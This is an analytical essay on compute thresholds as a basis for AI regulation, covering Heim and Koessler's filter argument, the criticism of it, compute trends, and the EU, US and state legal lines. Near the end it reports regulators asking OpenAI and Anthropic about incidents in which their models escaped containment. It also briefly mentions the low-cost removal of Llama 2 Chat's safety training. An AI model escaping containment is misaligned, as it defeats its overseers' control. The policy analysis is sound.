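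Scharre expected rising costs to leave only a few companies at the frontier, while older capabilities spread quickly because training a model to any fixed level was getting cheaper. His prediction that few developers would remain therefore applies only to the newest models.

Later in 2024, Heim and Koessler (2024), in *Training Compute Thresholds*, gave the fullest defence of using compute to decide which models to regulate. Each of the five works uses the measurements for a different purpose:

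| Work | Measurements it cites | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| Heim's 2021 series | OpenAI's 3.4-month doubling, next to his own 6.2 months | To show that compute has become a major input to AI |
| Anderljung and colleagues | A chart of Sevilla and colleagues' data | To show that scaling has driven progress, and that 10^26 FLOP was probably above any model so far |
| Sastry and colleagues | OpenAI's 2018 post and Epoch AI's dataset | To date the start of deep learning, and to show that compute matters |
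| Scharre | Epoch AI's trends in compute and efficiency | To project the size and cost of future models |
| Heim and Koessler | Epoch AI's growth of about 4× a year | To describe the growth in scale, and to argue that small counting errors matter little |

These works aren't independent. Six of the nineteen people who wrote the 2024 paper on computing power also co-wrote *Frontier AI Regulation*, and Heim worked on three of the five. Most of their growth rates come from versions of the same dataset, though their policy arguments don't depend on the exact figure.

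*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) describes extra scrutiny based on training compute as the main emerging approach to regulating advanced AI. It gives much the same reason as Anderljung and colleagues: rules based directly on capabilities would be better, but people often discover what a system can do only after its developer has trained or even released it.

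### Heim and Koessler's case for a first filter

Heim and Koessler argue that training compute is currently the best available measure for picking out general-purpose models that deserve regulators' attention, but that regulators shouldn't use it to decide what happens to those models afterwards. In their view, a crude measure can trigger light, provisional duties, such as notifying the government and testing the model, while burdensome or final decisions need a better one.

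The first advantage they claim is that compute is easy to quantify. A developer can calculate it from the model's design or from hardware records, and the result is a single number that doesn't go out of date as benchmarks do. No standard counting method existed when they wrote, but they didn't think the details were critical. Compute was growing about 4× a year, so an error of a factor of two amounts to six months of growth. That reasoning works well for tracking the frontier, but less well for a company whose model falls just above or just below a legal limit.

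Compute is also known early. The developer has an exact figure before release and a good estimate before training, because developers plan runs that cost millions of dollars. Regulators can therefore set conditions on the training itself, such as stronger cybersecurity before the run begins, to make the model harder to steal. Benchmark scores and user numbers come too late for this.

Outsiders can also check compute. A cloud company knows how many chips a customer used and for how long, so it can confirm the total without seeing the model's design or training data, whereas testing a model's capabilities usually requires access to the model. This check works best when a developer rents its chips, because a company that trains in its own data centre, as xAI does, has no separate provider to confirm its figures.

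Heim and Koessler add that it is hard to avoid regulation by manipulating training compute. A developer could adjust a model's score on a particular test without making the model much less useful, whereas using less training compute with the same methods produces a worse model. Better algorithms reduce the compute needed, but Heim and Koessler regard this as ordinary progress, not evasion.

Finally, compute tracks a developer's resources. Heim and Koessler estimate that a run of 10^25 FLOP costs about $7 million and one of 10^26 about $70 million, so small companies and universities would mostly fall below a high limit. These estimates are low. They assume $1.80 per H100-hour, which Heim and Koessler call rather optimistic, and at that price $70 million implies 72% utilisation. At a more usual 40%, the larger run would cost about $126 million. Sastry and colleagues say that 10^26 FLOP would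 cost at least $100 million to rent, but the inputs in their footnote give $100 million for GPT-4, which used a fifth as much compute, and more than $500 million for 10^26 FLOP. All these figures put a run of 10^26 FLOP beyond a university's budget in 2024, though they differ by a factor of seven.

Compute's most important feature as a basis for policy is its connection with risk, which Heim and Koessler call perhaps its most controversial feature. Compute correlates with a model's loss, loss with capabilities, and capabilities with risk, but each correlation is imperfect. For example, if each were 0.8 and nothing else connected the four quantities, the correlation between compute and risk would be only 0.8³ ≈ 0.51. Risk also depends on things outside the model, such as how many people want to misuse it and how well society can defend itself. Heim and Koessler therefore call compute a "very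 crude proxy" for risk.

For this reason they want it to be only an initial filter. Models below the limit need no special attention. Models above it undergo evaluations and risk assessments, and the results determine which safeguards the developer must adopt. Some precautions, such as stronger security, can apply as soon as a model crosses the limit, but the developer should be able to drop them if tests show they are unnecessary. Other laws work similarly. The US Environmental Protection Agency first checks whether a contaminant exceeds a set concentration and only then does a full risk assessment. The EU places extra duties on online platforms with at least 45 million monthly users in the Union.

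Heim and Koessler also conclude that most AI rules should not depend on training compute. Whether hiring software discriminates depends on how an employer uses it, for example, and a small model can infringe copyright as easily as a large one.

One of their recommendations has aged badly. They advised regulators to count only pretraining, because later training was hard to track and usually took about 1% as much compute. They also expected that improvements made after pretraining would not let a model catch up with others pretrained on orders of magnitude more compute. Reasoning models appeared within months, and one of them, DeepSeek-R1, did as well as GPT-4.5 with about a hundredth of its training compute. Their claim that such improvements would not change the ranking much once everyone had them is harder to test. GPT-5 is some evidence against it, because it outscores Grok 4, another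 reasoning model, with an estimated eighth of the compute.

### Stronger uses of compute

Other proposals would do more with compute than sort models for inspection. Sastry and colleagues describe a range of them, which they divide into ways to see what developers are doing, to steer chips towards particular users, and to enforce rules. Some are modest, such as a registry of AI chips or subsidised computing for academics. Others are drastic:

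- Chip makers could limit how fast chips communicate outside a small group, so that nobody can join thousands of them into a large cluster.
- Chips could require a licence that the regulator renews remotely, and slow down or stop if it expires.
- Large training runs could require digital approval from several parties, on the model of the locks that stop one person from arming a nuclear weapon.

Sastry and colleagues call these enforcement ideas highly speculative, and they disagree among themselves about which policies would be desirable. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* suggests making access to the newest chips conditional on joining a regulatory scheme. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) goes further and proposes using the compute threshold to trigger a pause in development. It argues that tests for dangerous capabilities shouldn't be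 the main trigger because they can't find dangers nobody has thought of.

Mistakes do much more harm under a cap or a pause than under a filter. A filter that catches a harmless model makes the developer file a report and run some tests, while a cap or a pause stops useful work. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) makes the same distinction and concludes that compute thresholds should not determine when a risky activity may go ahead. A supporter of the pause proposal might reply that no better measure exists for unknown dangers. That is a reason to be cautious about large runs, but it doesn't make compute a more accurate guide to which of them are dangerous.

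Stronger uses also give more power to whoever controls the chips. Sastry and colleagues list threats to privacy, leaks of trade secrets and the risk that governments or large companies abuse central control. Their main safeguard is to exclude ordinary computing. They estimate that AI chips for data centres were less than 1% of high-end chips made in 2022 and about one in 400,000 of all chips. Regulators could therefore monitor the largest clusters without monitoring personal computers, although this does little to protect the companies that own those clusters.

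### Does compute still track risk?

Sara Hooker, who then led the research lab of the AI company Cohere, wrote the best-known criticism of the idea, *On the Limits of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* (2024). She is also listed as an author of *Frontier AI Regulation*, though according to a note there, listed authors don't necessarily agree with every claim. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) quotes her central claim, that "the relationship between compute and risk is highly uncertain and rapidly changing". She concluded that fixed thresholds were shortsighted and likely to fail. One reason she gave is that training totals leave out compute used at inference, for instance when a model produces several answers and keeps the best.

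Heim and Koessler replied that Hooker had raised relevant challenges but had paid too little attention to what thresholds are for and how existing laws use them. They accepted, citing her, that compute is a crude measure, but disagreed with her about whether it is good enough to decide who gets tested. They also expected the link between compute and risk to weaken gradually, while Hooker thought it was already changing fast.

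Hooker was closer to right about the pace, given how quickly reasoning models changed the compute needed for a given score. Her conclusion about filters does not follow as directly, because a filter only has to catch the models most likely to bring new dangers, not rank them. By Epoch AI's estimates, GPT-4.5, Claude Opus 4, Grok 4 and GPT-5 all used more than 10^25 FLOP, so a line there would have caught them but missed DeepSeek-R1. A line at 10^26 would have missed GPT-5. The objection is much stronger against a cap or a pause, which uses the compute figure itself as the measure of danger.

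Compute thresholds fail more clearly for specialised models. AlphaFold 2, DeepMind's program for predicting the shapes of proteins, took less than 10^23 FLOP to train, under a hundredth of GPT-4's total. Heim and Koessler say that biological tools generally take about 100 times less compute to train than general-purpose models, so a threshold low enough to catch them would cover a large number of developers. They are unsure whether a compute threshold makes sense in biology at all.

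People can also alter a finished model cheaply. Sastry and colleagues describe how researchers used $200 and one GPU to remove the safety training from Meta's Llama 2 Chat, whose parameters anyone could download. A filter on training compute can require the original developer to consider this risk before release, but it can't cover people who alter the model later. Sastry and colleagues conclude that such cases need other policies, and limits on chips would not help either, since one GPU was enough.

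### Does talent matter more than compute?

*The Main Resource is the Human* (2023), a CSET survey of more than 400 AI researchers, found that talent was a larger constraint than compute for most of them. This is compatible with the claim that compute decides who can build the best models, because most AI researchers don't train frontier models. They can be short of skilled colleagues while the few companies at the frontier are short of chips. The filter depends only on conditions at those companies.

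The survey is a bigger problem for policies that treat compute as the main way to control AI research in general. If most researchers need people more than chips, giving academics more computing power will help fewer of them than OpenAI's 2019 addendum implied. Rationing chips would do less to slow research that needs few of them, including work on better algorithms.

Sastry and colleagues partially answer this by arguing that talent may be important and still be a poor target for regulation. Nobody has a good way to measure it, and privacy and freedom of association rightly limit what governments can do to control it. This explains why policymakers look to compute even if talent matters more, but it doesn't show that controlling compute would have much effect where compute isn't the constraint.

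### What happens when old capabilities get cheap?

Scharre estimated that the cost of training a model to a given level of capability falls about 1,000-fold in five years, or roughly 4× a year. Epoch AI's later figures for algorithms and chip prices together give a similar fall of 4× to 4.5× a year. A capability that costs $100 million today would cost $10 million in about 20 months and about $100,000 in five years. The cost would fall faster if the higher estimates of algorithmic progress are right.

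This affects the claim that only a few developers can make the most capable models. Sastry and colleagues respond by distinguishing relative from absolute capability. The compute needed to train a model as capable as GPT-4 falls every year, but the compute needed to train a frontier model keeps rising. As long as extra compute makes models more capable, a small number of companies will reach each new level first, and a rule based on compute can cover them.

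Whether that is enough depends on what the rule is for. A filter gives regulators a chance to see a dangerous capability before it spreads and to prepare defences, but they have little time. Anderljung and colleagues observe that other developers commonly match or improve on new results within one to two years, which is about how long the cost takes to fall tenfold. Keeping a capability away from some group for good is much harder, because the compute the group needs shrinks every year. Export controls and caps on chips can delay the spread, but they can't prevent it if algorithms keep improving and stay public.

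Cheaper compute also brings more companies above any fixed threshold. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (2025) gives median forecasts of 165 models above 10^25 FLOP and 81 above 10^26 by the end of 2028, with the number rising faster each year. One company may account for many of these models. Even so, a rule that covers 165 models no longer singles out a handful, and regulators might not have the staff to examine them all. This is a direct objection to using compute as a filter, because one of the filter's main advantages is that it spares most developers.

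Heim and Koessler accept that regulators will have to move the threshold, but there are reasons to move it in either direction. Algorithms improve each year, so newer models trained with 10^25 FLOP are more capable, which is a reason to lower it. Cheaper chips bring smaller companies under the rule, and experience may show that models just above the threshold are harmless, which are reasons to raise it. Anderljung and colleagues suggested a formula that would lower the threshold automatically as algorithms improve, much as some laws adjust sums of money for inflation. This would keep the rule aimed at a constant level of capability but increase the number of models it covers.

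## How were the legal thresholds chosen, and how have they aged?

Most legal thresholds use one of two numbers. American rules apply above 10^26 operations, and the strictest duties for AI models in the EU's AI Act apply above 10^25. Officials published little about why they picked these figures, and no rule includes a calculation linking its number to a level of danger. In late 2023, the American threshold was five times GPT-4's estimated training compute, and the European threshold was half of it. The compute used in the largest known training run has since grown 25-fold.

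| Rule | Line | What crossing it triggers | Status in November 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| US Executive Order 14110 (October 2023) | 10^26, or 10^23 for biological models | Reports to the federal government | Ended January 2025 |
| EU AI Act, Article 51 (2024) | 10^25 | Notification, risk assessment, incident reports, cybersecurity | In force |
| US AI Diffusion rule (January 2025) | 10^26 | Export licences for the parameters of closed models | Withdrawn May 2025 |
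| EU guidelines (July 2025) | 10^23 | Documentation, copyright policy, summary of training data | In use, not binding |
| California's SB 53 (September 2025) | 10^26 | Transparency and incident reports, plus a safety framework for large companies | In force since January 2026 |
| New York's RAISE Act (December 2025) | 10^26 | Safety framework and incident reports for large companies | Takes effect January 2027 |

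### The American line

Executive Order 14110, which President Biden signed in October 2023, required companies to tell the federal government about models they were training, or planned to train, with more than 10^26 integer or floating-point operations. They had to report how they protected the model's parameters from theft and the results of their safety tests. For models trained mainly on biological sequences, such as proteins, the threshold was 10^23 operations. Companies also had to report any computing cluster with a peak speed above 10^20 operations per second.

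The order does not explain these numbers or cite a source for them. They were temporary, to apply until the Secretary of Commerce set better technical conditions. The drafters may have taken 10^26 from Anderljung and colleagues, who had suggested it a few months earlier as probably more compute than had been used to train any existing model.

The order's cluster threshold is consistent with its model threshold. At 40% utilisation, a cluster with a peak of 10^20 operations per second would perform 10^26 operations in 29 days, so any cluster above the threshold could complete a reportable run in about a month. Reaching that peak takes about 101,000 H100 chips using 16-bit arithmetic. The order didn't specify a number format, and chips do 8-bit arithmetic up to twice as fast, so counting 8-bit operations would have covered clusters of about half that size.

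Donald Trump revoked the order on his first day in office, in January 2025. No model released by then is known to have used more than 10^26 operations in training. The threshold for biological models was lower relative to the models of the time, and EvolutionaryScale passed it in June 2024 with ESM3, a protein model it reported training with about 10^24 operations.

A week before the order ended, the US Commerce Department issued the AI Diffusion rule, which mainly controlled exports of chips. It also required a licence to send the parameters of closed models abroad if training had taken more than 10^26 operations. Models whose parameters anyone could download were exempt, as were closed models less powerful than the best downloadable model. The department withdrew the rule in May 2025, two days before companies had to comply.

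The threshold of 10^26 operations remains in state law. California's legislature first used it in SB 1047, a 2024 bill that covered models trained with more compute than that at a cost of more than $100 million. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill, arguing that a law aimed only at the largest and most expensive models could give the public a false sense of security, because smaller specialised models might be just as dangerous. A year later he signed SB 53, which has the same compute threshold but imposes lighter duties.

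Under California's SB 53, a developer above the compute threshold must publish a report when it releases a new model and tell the state about serious safety incidents. If its yearly revenue is above $500 million, it must also publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks. The compute total includes any fine-tuning or reinforcement learning the developer does later. New York's RAISE Act began with a $100 million cost test like that of SB 1047, but Governor Kathy Hochul signed it on condition of amendments that brought it closer to SB 53, including the $500 million revenue test. Illinois has its own frontier-model measure, SB 315.

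Because of the revenue test, a university or start-up that trains a model using more than 10^26 operations has fewer duties in California than a large company that does the same. Falling compute prices alone therefore won't bring small developers under the full set of rules.

### The European line

The EU AI Act's heaviest duties for models apply to those with "high-impact capabilities", defined as capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. Article 51 presumes that a general-purpose model has them if its training took more than 10^25 operations. The developer must then assess and reduce the model's risks, report serious incidents and protect the model from theft, according to the European Commission's *General-purpose AI obligations under the AI Act* and its detailed guidelines.

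The Act's preamble explains why compute is a useful measure, but not why the threshold is 10^25. The Commission gave the clearest reason on record in its published questions and answers about the Act, where it explained that the threshold captured the most advanced models of the time, namely GPT-4 and probably Gemini, and that nobody yet understood their capabilities well enough. So the Commission seems to have started from the models it wanted to cover and chosen a round number below their training compute. By Epoch AI's estimates, Gemini 1.0 Ultra's training compute was five times the threshold when negotiators agreed on the Act in December 2023.

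Article 52 gives a developer two weeks to notify the European Commission once a model meets the condition or the developer learns that it will. In practice, developers often have to notify before training starts, because the Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) tell them to estimate total training compute before the main pretraining run. A developer whose estimate is below the threshold has to keep checking its actual compute use throughout the model's life. The notification must give the total to two significant figures and explain how the developer calculated it.

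The developer can argue at the same time that its model doesn't belong in the category. The developer bears the burden of proof, and its duties continue while the Commission decides. Benchmark results, including forecasts for a model still in training, count as evidence. The Commission will also consider how far the model is above 10^25, so an argument that might work at 1.2 × 10^25 would be harder to make at 10^26. A developer can't use its safeguards as an argument, because in the Commission's view the model still poses the risks they are meant to control.

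The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold if its capabilities or impact are equivalent, either on its own initiative or after an alert from a panel of independent scientists. Six months after a designation, the developer can ask for a reassessment if it has new reasons. The European threshold is therefore closer than a simple cutoff to the filter that Heim and Koessler proposed, although the duties begin before anyone has reviewed the model.

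For the first year, developers had these duties but the Commission couldn't enforce them. Stan (2026) reports in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* that the Commission's enforcement powers took effect on 2 August 2026. The Commission can now evaluate models, restrict access to them, and fine developers up to 3% of global turnover or €15 million. Developers of models released before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply.

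### The lower European line and the counting rules

Much lighter duties apply to all general-purpose models. Developers must document each model, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. The Act defines these models by their generality, which is hard to check, so the 2025 guidelines use 10^23 operations as a rough test for models that generate text, speech, images or video.

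The guidelines explain the 10^23 FLOP threshold in more detail than any other number. The Act's preamble mentions models with at least a billion parameters, so the Commission looked up how much compute developers typically use to train models of about that size. The eight models it lists have 0.6 to 3.8 billion parameters and were trained with 7.5 × 10^22 to 6.5 × 10^23 FLOP, with a median of about 1.6 × 10^23. Seven of the eight are at or above the threshold.

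The choice of examples affected the result. In the public consultation, the Commission had proposed a different value and listed several models that took less than 10^23 FLOP to train. It later dropped these models as unrepresentative because non-commercial groups had trained them for research. Parameters and compute are only loosely related in the remaining models. The largest, with 3.8 billion parameters, took the least compute, and one with 600 million took almost twice as much.

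At $2 per H100-hour and 40% utilisation, 10^23 FLOP costs about $140,000, so this threshold covers many small companies. Under the same assumptions, 10^25 FLOP costs $14 million and 10^26 FLOP costs $140 million. The threshold has exceptions in both directions. A model trained with 10^24 FLOP only to transcribe speech is not a general-purpose model, because it can do just one kind of task. An unusually capable model trained with less than 10^23 FLOP can also qualify as general-purpose.

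Under the guidelines, a company that modifies someone else's model generally becomes responsible as its developer if the modification uses more than a third of the compute that went into the original.

The two European lines use different totals. For 10^23, a developer counts only the compute that directly updates the model's parameters. For 10^25, it counts nearly everything that contributes to the model's capabilities:

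- pretraining, fine-tuning and other later training
- generating private synthetic training data, including the samples that the developer throws away
- the training of any other models whose parameters it merges into this one.

If a developer generates 100 sample texts and trains on the best ten, it must count the compute for all 100. It can leave out the compute used to generate synthetic data that anyone can download, to test safety, and to run failed experiments that taught its researchers something but added nothing to the model. All operations count equally, whatever their numerical precision.

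The legal total is therefore larger than the final-run figure that most datasets report, and a model that Epoch AI lists slightly below 10^25 could legally be above it. The guidelines also call for the developer's estimate to be accurate within 30%. Even Epoch AI's "confident" estimates are too rough to show whether a model near the threshold is legally above it.

Rules of this kind still don't count the compute used to run a finished model. Ansari (2026) finds in *Beyond Training* that neither the EU Act nor the American order attached any duty to compute used for inference.

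### Testing the lines against the trend

At 5× a year, frontier training compute grows tenfold in about 17 months. That is the gap between the European threshold of 10^25 FLOP and the American threshold of 10^26. GPT-4, released in March 2023, used 2 × 10^25 FLOP, a fifth of the American threshold. Extrapolating from GPT-4 at that growth rate would have put the first model above 10^26 FLOP in about March 2024, five months after Biden signed his executive order.

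The first models that Epoch AI estimates to be above 10^26 FLOP, Grok 3 and GPT-4.5, came out in February 2025, eleven months later than the trend from GPT-4 implied. Growth had not slowed, though, because extending that trend to February 2025 gives 4.4 × 10^26 FLOP, and Epoch AI's original estimate for Grok 3 is 4.6 × 10^26. Its lower figure for Grok 3 implies growth of 4.1× a year. The threshold was crossed late because the record stayed at 5 × 10^25 for 14 months before rising about ninefold with Grok 3.

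A regulator can therefore predict the size of the largest models quite well and still be wrong by a year about when one will cross a given threshold. Here that error limited what the order achieved, because Trump revoked it a month before those models came out. The training runs must have been under way by then, so the developers probably had to report them while the order was in force, but no model of that size was released before it was revoked.

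The next table compares each threshold with the largest training run known when officials adopted it. For the EU, the table uses the date of the political agreement on the Act.

| Rule | Adopted | Largest known run at the time (FLOP) | Line as a multiple of that run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Executive Order 14110 | October 2023 | GPT-4, 2 × 10^25 | 5 |
| EU AI Act | December 2023 | Gemini 1.0 Ultra, 5 × 10^25 | 0.2 |
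| AI Diffusion rule | January 2025 | Gemini 1.0 Ultra, 5 × 10^25 | 2 |
| SB 53 | September 2025 | Grok 4, 5 × 10^26 | 0.2 |
| RAISE Act | December 2025 | Grok 4, 5 × 10^26 | 0.2 |

The threshold in Biden's order was meant for future models, as no released model had reached it. When California and New York adopted the same threshold two years later, it was a fifth of the compute used in the largest training run, the same fraction as the EU's threshold in 2023. Unlike the order, the state laws cover models already on the market, and their threshold will fall further below the frontier each year.

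A compute threshold can still miss important models, including GPT-5 if Epoch AI's estimate of its training compute is right. OpenAI would remain a frontier developer in California because of GPT-4.5, so it would still need a safety framework and have to report incidents. But SB 53 requires a report at release only for models above the threshold. Chen and colleagues argue from their results that developers can reach high capability on training budgets far smaller than these thresholds suggest.

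### How many models are above each line?

Epoch AI counted more than 30 publicly announced models above 10^25 FLOP by June 2025, a little over two years after GPT-4 became the first. Counts can be much lower for reasons that have little to do with the models.

The number of models counted as above 10^25 FLOP depends partly on how much certainty the counter requires. Epoch AI's estimate for GPT-4 is speculative, and the true total could be anywhere from about 6 × 10^23 to 6 × 10^26 FLOP. A list limited to models that are certainly above 10^25 would therefore leave out GPT-4, which the threshold was meant to cover. A list that excluded estimates based on benchmark scores would omit Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

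EU law and Epoch AI may also differ on what counts as one model. The Commission treats everything that a developer builds from the same large pretraining run as a single model. A company may sell a standard version, a reasoning version and several updates under different names, and Epoch AI may list each one separately. The law covers only models that developers offer in the EU, but its broader rules for counting compute bring in some models that an estimate of the final training run alone would leave out.

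An official count of models with systemic risk should eventually be possible. Article 52, as reproduced by activeMind.legal, requires the Commission to publish a list of these models and keep it up to date, subject to the protection of trade secrets.

The number of models above these thresholds will probably rise quickly. Kumar and Manning's *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* gives median forecasts of 165 models above 10^25 (90% interval 103 to 306) and 81 above 10^26 (45 to 148) by the end of 2028. Going from 30 models above 10^25 in mid-2025 to 165 would be growth of about 1.6× a year. That is much slower than the growth in compute, but it would still add more than three models a month on average.

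Their forecasts show that raising the threshold would not help for long. Raising it tenfold, from 10^25 to 10^26, would only halve the number of models above it in 2028, leaving 81, which is still far more than the 30 or so above the European threshold in 2025. Because frontier compute is growing tenfold every 17 months, the threshold would soon have to be raised again.

### Fixed lines and moving lines

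Kumar and Manning also tested a threshold set relative to the largest training run so far. They estimate that a rule covering every model within a factor of ten of that run would apply to 14 to 16 new models a year from 2025 to 2028. The number stays nearly constant because the threshold rises with the frontier, so a regulator could plan its staffing around it.

Developers would find such a rule harder to plan for. Had it applied in early 2025, the threshold would have been about 5 × 10^24 FLOP, because Gemini 1.0 Ultra was the largest known model. Grok 3 would have raised it to 4.6 × 10^25 on the day of its release. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released later that month with an estimated 3.4 × 10^25, would have fallen below the threshold, although it outscored both GPT-4 and GPT-4.5 on Epoch AI's capability index. One company's unusually large run can exempt its competitors' models from the rules,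 much as AlphaGo Zero caused other models to be excluded from researchers' samples.

A threshold that moves with the largest training run also requires knowing how much compute that run used. This is a problem for outsiders, who have seen no confirmed total above Grok 4's since July 2025. A regulator that receives developers' figures could set the threshold, but it would have to publish a number derived from one company's confidential data.

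A threshold set in dollars allows more compute each year, because the compute a dollar buys grows about 1.5× a year. SB 1047 paired a compute threshold of 10^26 FLOP with a cost threshold of $100 million. At 2024 prices, a run of 10^26 FLOP cost well over $100 million, so the cost threshold would have exempted hardly any model above the compute threshold. After five years, the same run would cost about $19 million, and the cost threshold would determine which models were covered. The amount of compute it allows would rise too slowly to keep up with the frontier, but fast enough to exempt some smaller developers.

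The AI Diffusion rule tied its threshold to the best model that anyone could download. That made sense for an export control, since restricting a closed model achieves little if a better one is freely available. It would be a strange basis for a safety rule, because releasing a powerful open model would then reduce other developers' obligations.

Whether a threshold should rise or fall over time depends on what it is meant to hold constant. The table starts from the EU's threshold in December 2023 and updates it to November 2026 in three ways.

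| What the rule keeps constant | Yearly change | Line in November 2026 (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|
| The number itself | none | 1 × 10^25 |
| Distance from the frontier | up 5× | 1 × 10^27 |
| Capability of a model at the line | down 3× | 4 × 10^23 |

After three years, the two moving lines differ by a factor of more than 2,000. The upper line assumes that the frontier has stayed on trend. If Grok 4 is still the largest run, that line would be lower, at 10^26. The lower line depends on the rate of algorithmic progress, which could be much faster than 3× a year. The lower line would be only about four times the level at which a model counts as general-purpose.

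The Act's definition of high-impact capabilities supports raising the compute threshold. A model has these capabilities if it matches the most advanced models, and the Commission explains in its guidelines that this is not a fixed level of ability. The threshold for presuming them is fixed, so it falls further behind the most advanced models every year. People worried about a particular danger, such as help with making a weapon, have a good reason to object to raising it. The danger doesn't shrink when stronger models appear, and the first model to pose it may soon be well behind the frontier.

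California's SB 53 requires the state's technology department to review the law's definitions every year, starting by January 2027, and to recommend changes. The legislature would still have to pass any changes.

### The EU's review

Article 51 requires the Commission to amend the thresholds when they no longer reflect the state of the art. It can do this without a new law, through a delegated act, which is a kind of secondary legislation. The article gives better algorithms and more efficient hardware as examples of what might make a change necessary, though the first is a reason to lower the thresholds and the second is a reason to raise them.

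Pressure to raise the threshold began before the duties applied. *EU countries will soon be informed on updating 'systemic' AI model threshold* (Bertuzzi, 2025) reported in July 2025 that France and Germany wanted a higher threshold to ease the burden on their own companies. Yoshua Bengio, a leading AI researcher who has called for stronger safety rules, also supported a revision, along with a way for developers to rebut the classification. Their motives differed, since a company just above 10^25 wants to avoid the duties, while a safety researcher may want regulators to focus on the most dangerous models.

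The Commission planned to brief member states in September 2025 and preferred to keep the threshold separate from its wider effort to simplify digital rules. In October the European Commission (2025) released six outside studies to help it apply the Act, including one on compute thresholds and one on identifying high-impact capabilities. The Digital Omnibus, the simplification package it proposed in November, did not address the threshold. The Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA), a lobby group whose members include Amazon, Apple and Google, complained that the package missed the chance to raise an "outdated compute threshold" (Euronews, 2025).

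*EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (LexisNexis, 2026) reports that an internal Commission note in February 2026 made a review of the threshold a priority for the year, but gave lower priority to work on the criteria for systemic risk. That order is awkward because, if the Commission raised the threshold to 10^26, models such as GPT-5 would no longer fall under the presumption of systemic risk, and the Commission would have to designate them one by one under the criteria it had put off.

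In *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test*, Bertuzzi (2026) wrote in April that the Commission had not committed to updating the threshold, although experts and governments had urged it to and tens of models were likely to pass the threshold within months. He described a conflict between keeping up with the market and giving companies rules they can rely on. A developer that planned its compliance around 10^25 has some reason to want the threshold left unchanged, even if it is too low.

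The Omnibus became law in July 2026 as the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026). It delayed the rules for high-risk uses of AI, such as hiring and credit scoring, but kept the original schedule for the duties on general-purpose models, as Mondaq's *EU Digital Omnibus On AI Enters Into Force* explains. It also left the threshold unchanged. According to Holistic AI's *Classification of General-Purpose AI Models as General-Purpose AI Models with Systemic Risk*, which checks Article 51 against the EU's consolidated text, the article's wording has not changed since lawmakers adopted it.

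Since then, officials have turned to enforcement. The Commission has asked OpenAI and Anthropic about incidents in which their models escaped containment. Its advisory panel of independent scientists met on 23 November 2026 to plan its first work on evaluations, cyberattacks, manipulation, weapons and loss of control (European Commission, *AI Act scientific panel holds second regular meeting*). The panel's published agenda did not include the threshold. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) also does not list the threshold among the topics of the 18 November meeting of the AI Board, where member states advise the Commission.

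Some campaigners now worry less about where the threshold is set than about whether developers report their compute truthfully. Uuk describes an open letter in which three civil society groups, supported by researchers including Stuart Russell, point out that the most demanding duties depend on developers' own declarations. The groups want the EU to build the capacity to verify those declarations, including how much compute a developer used.
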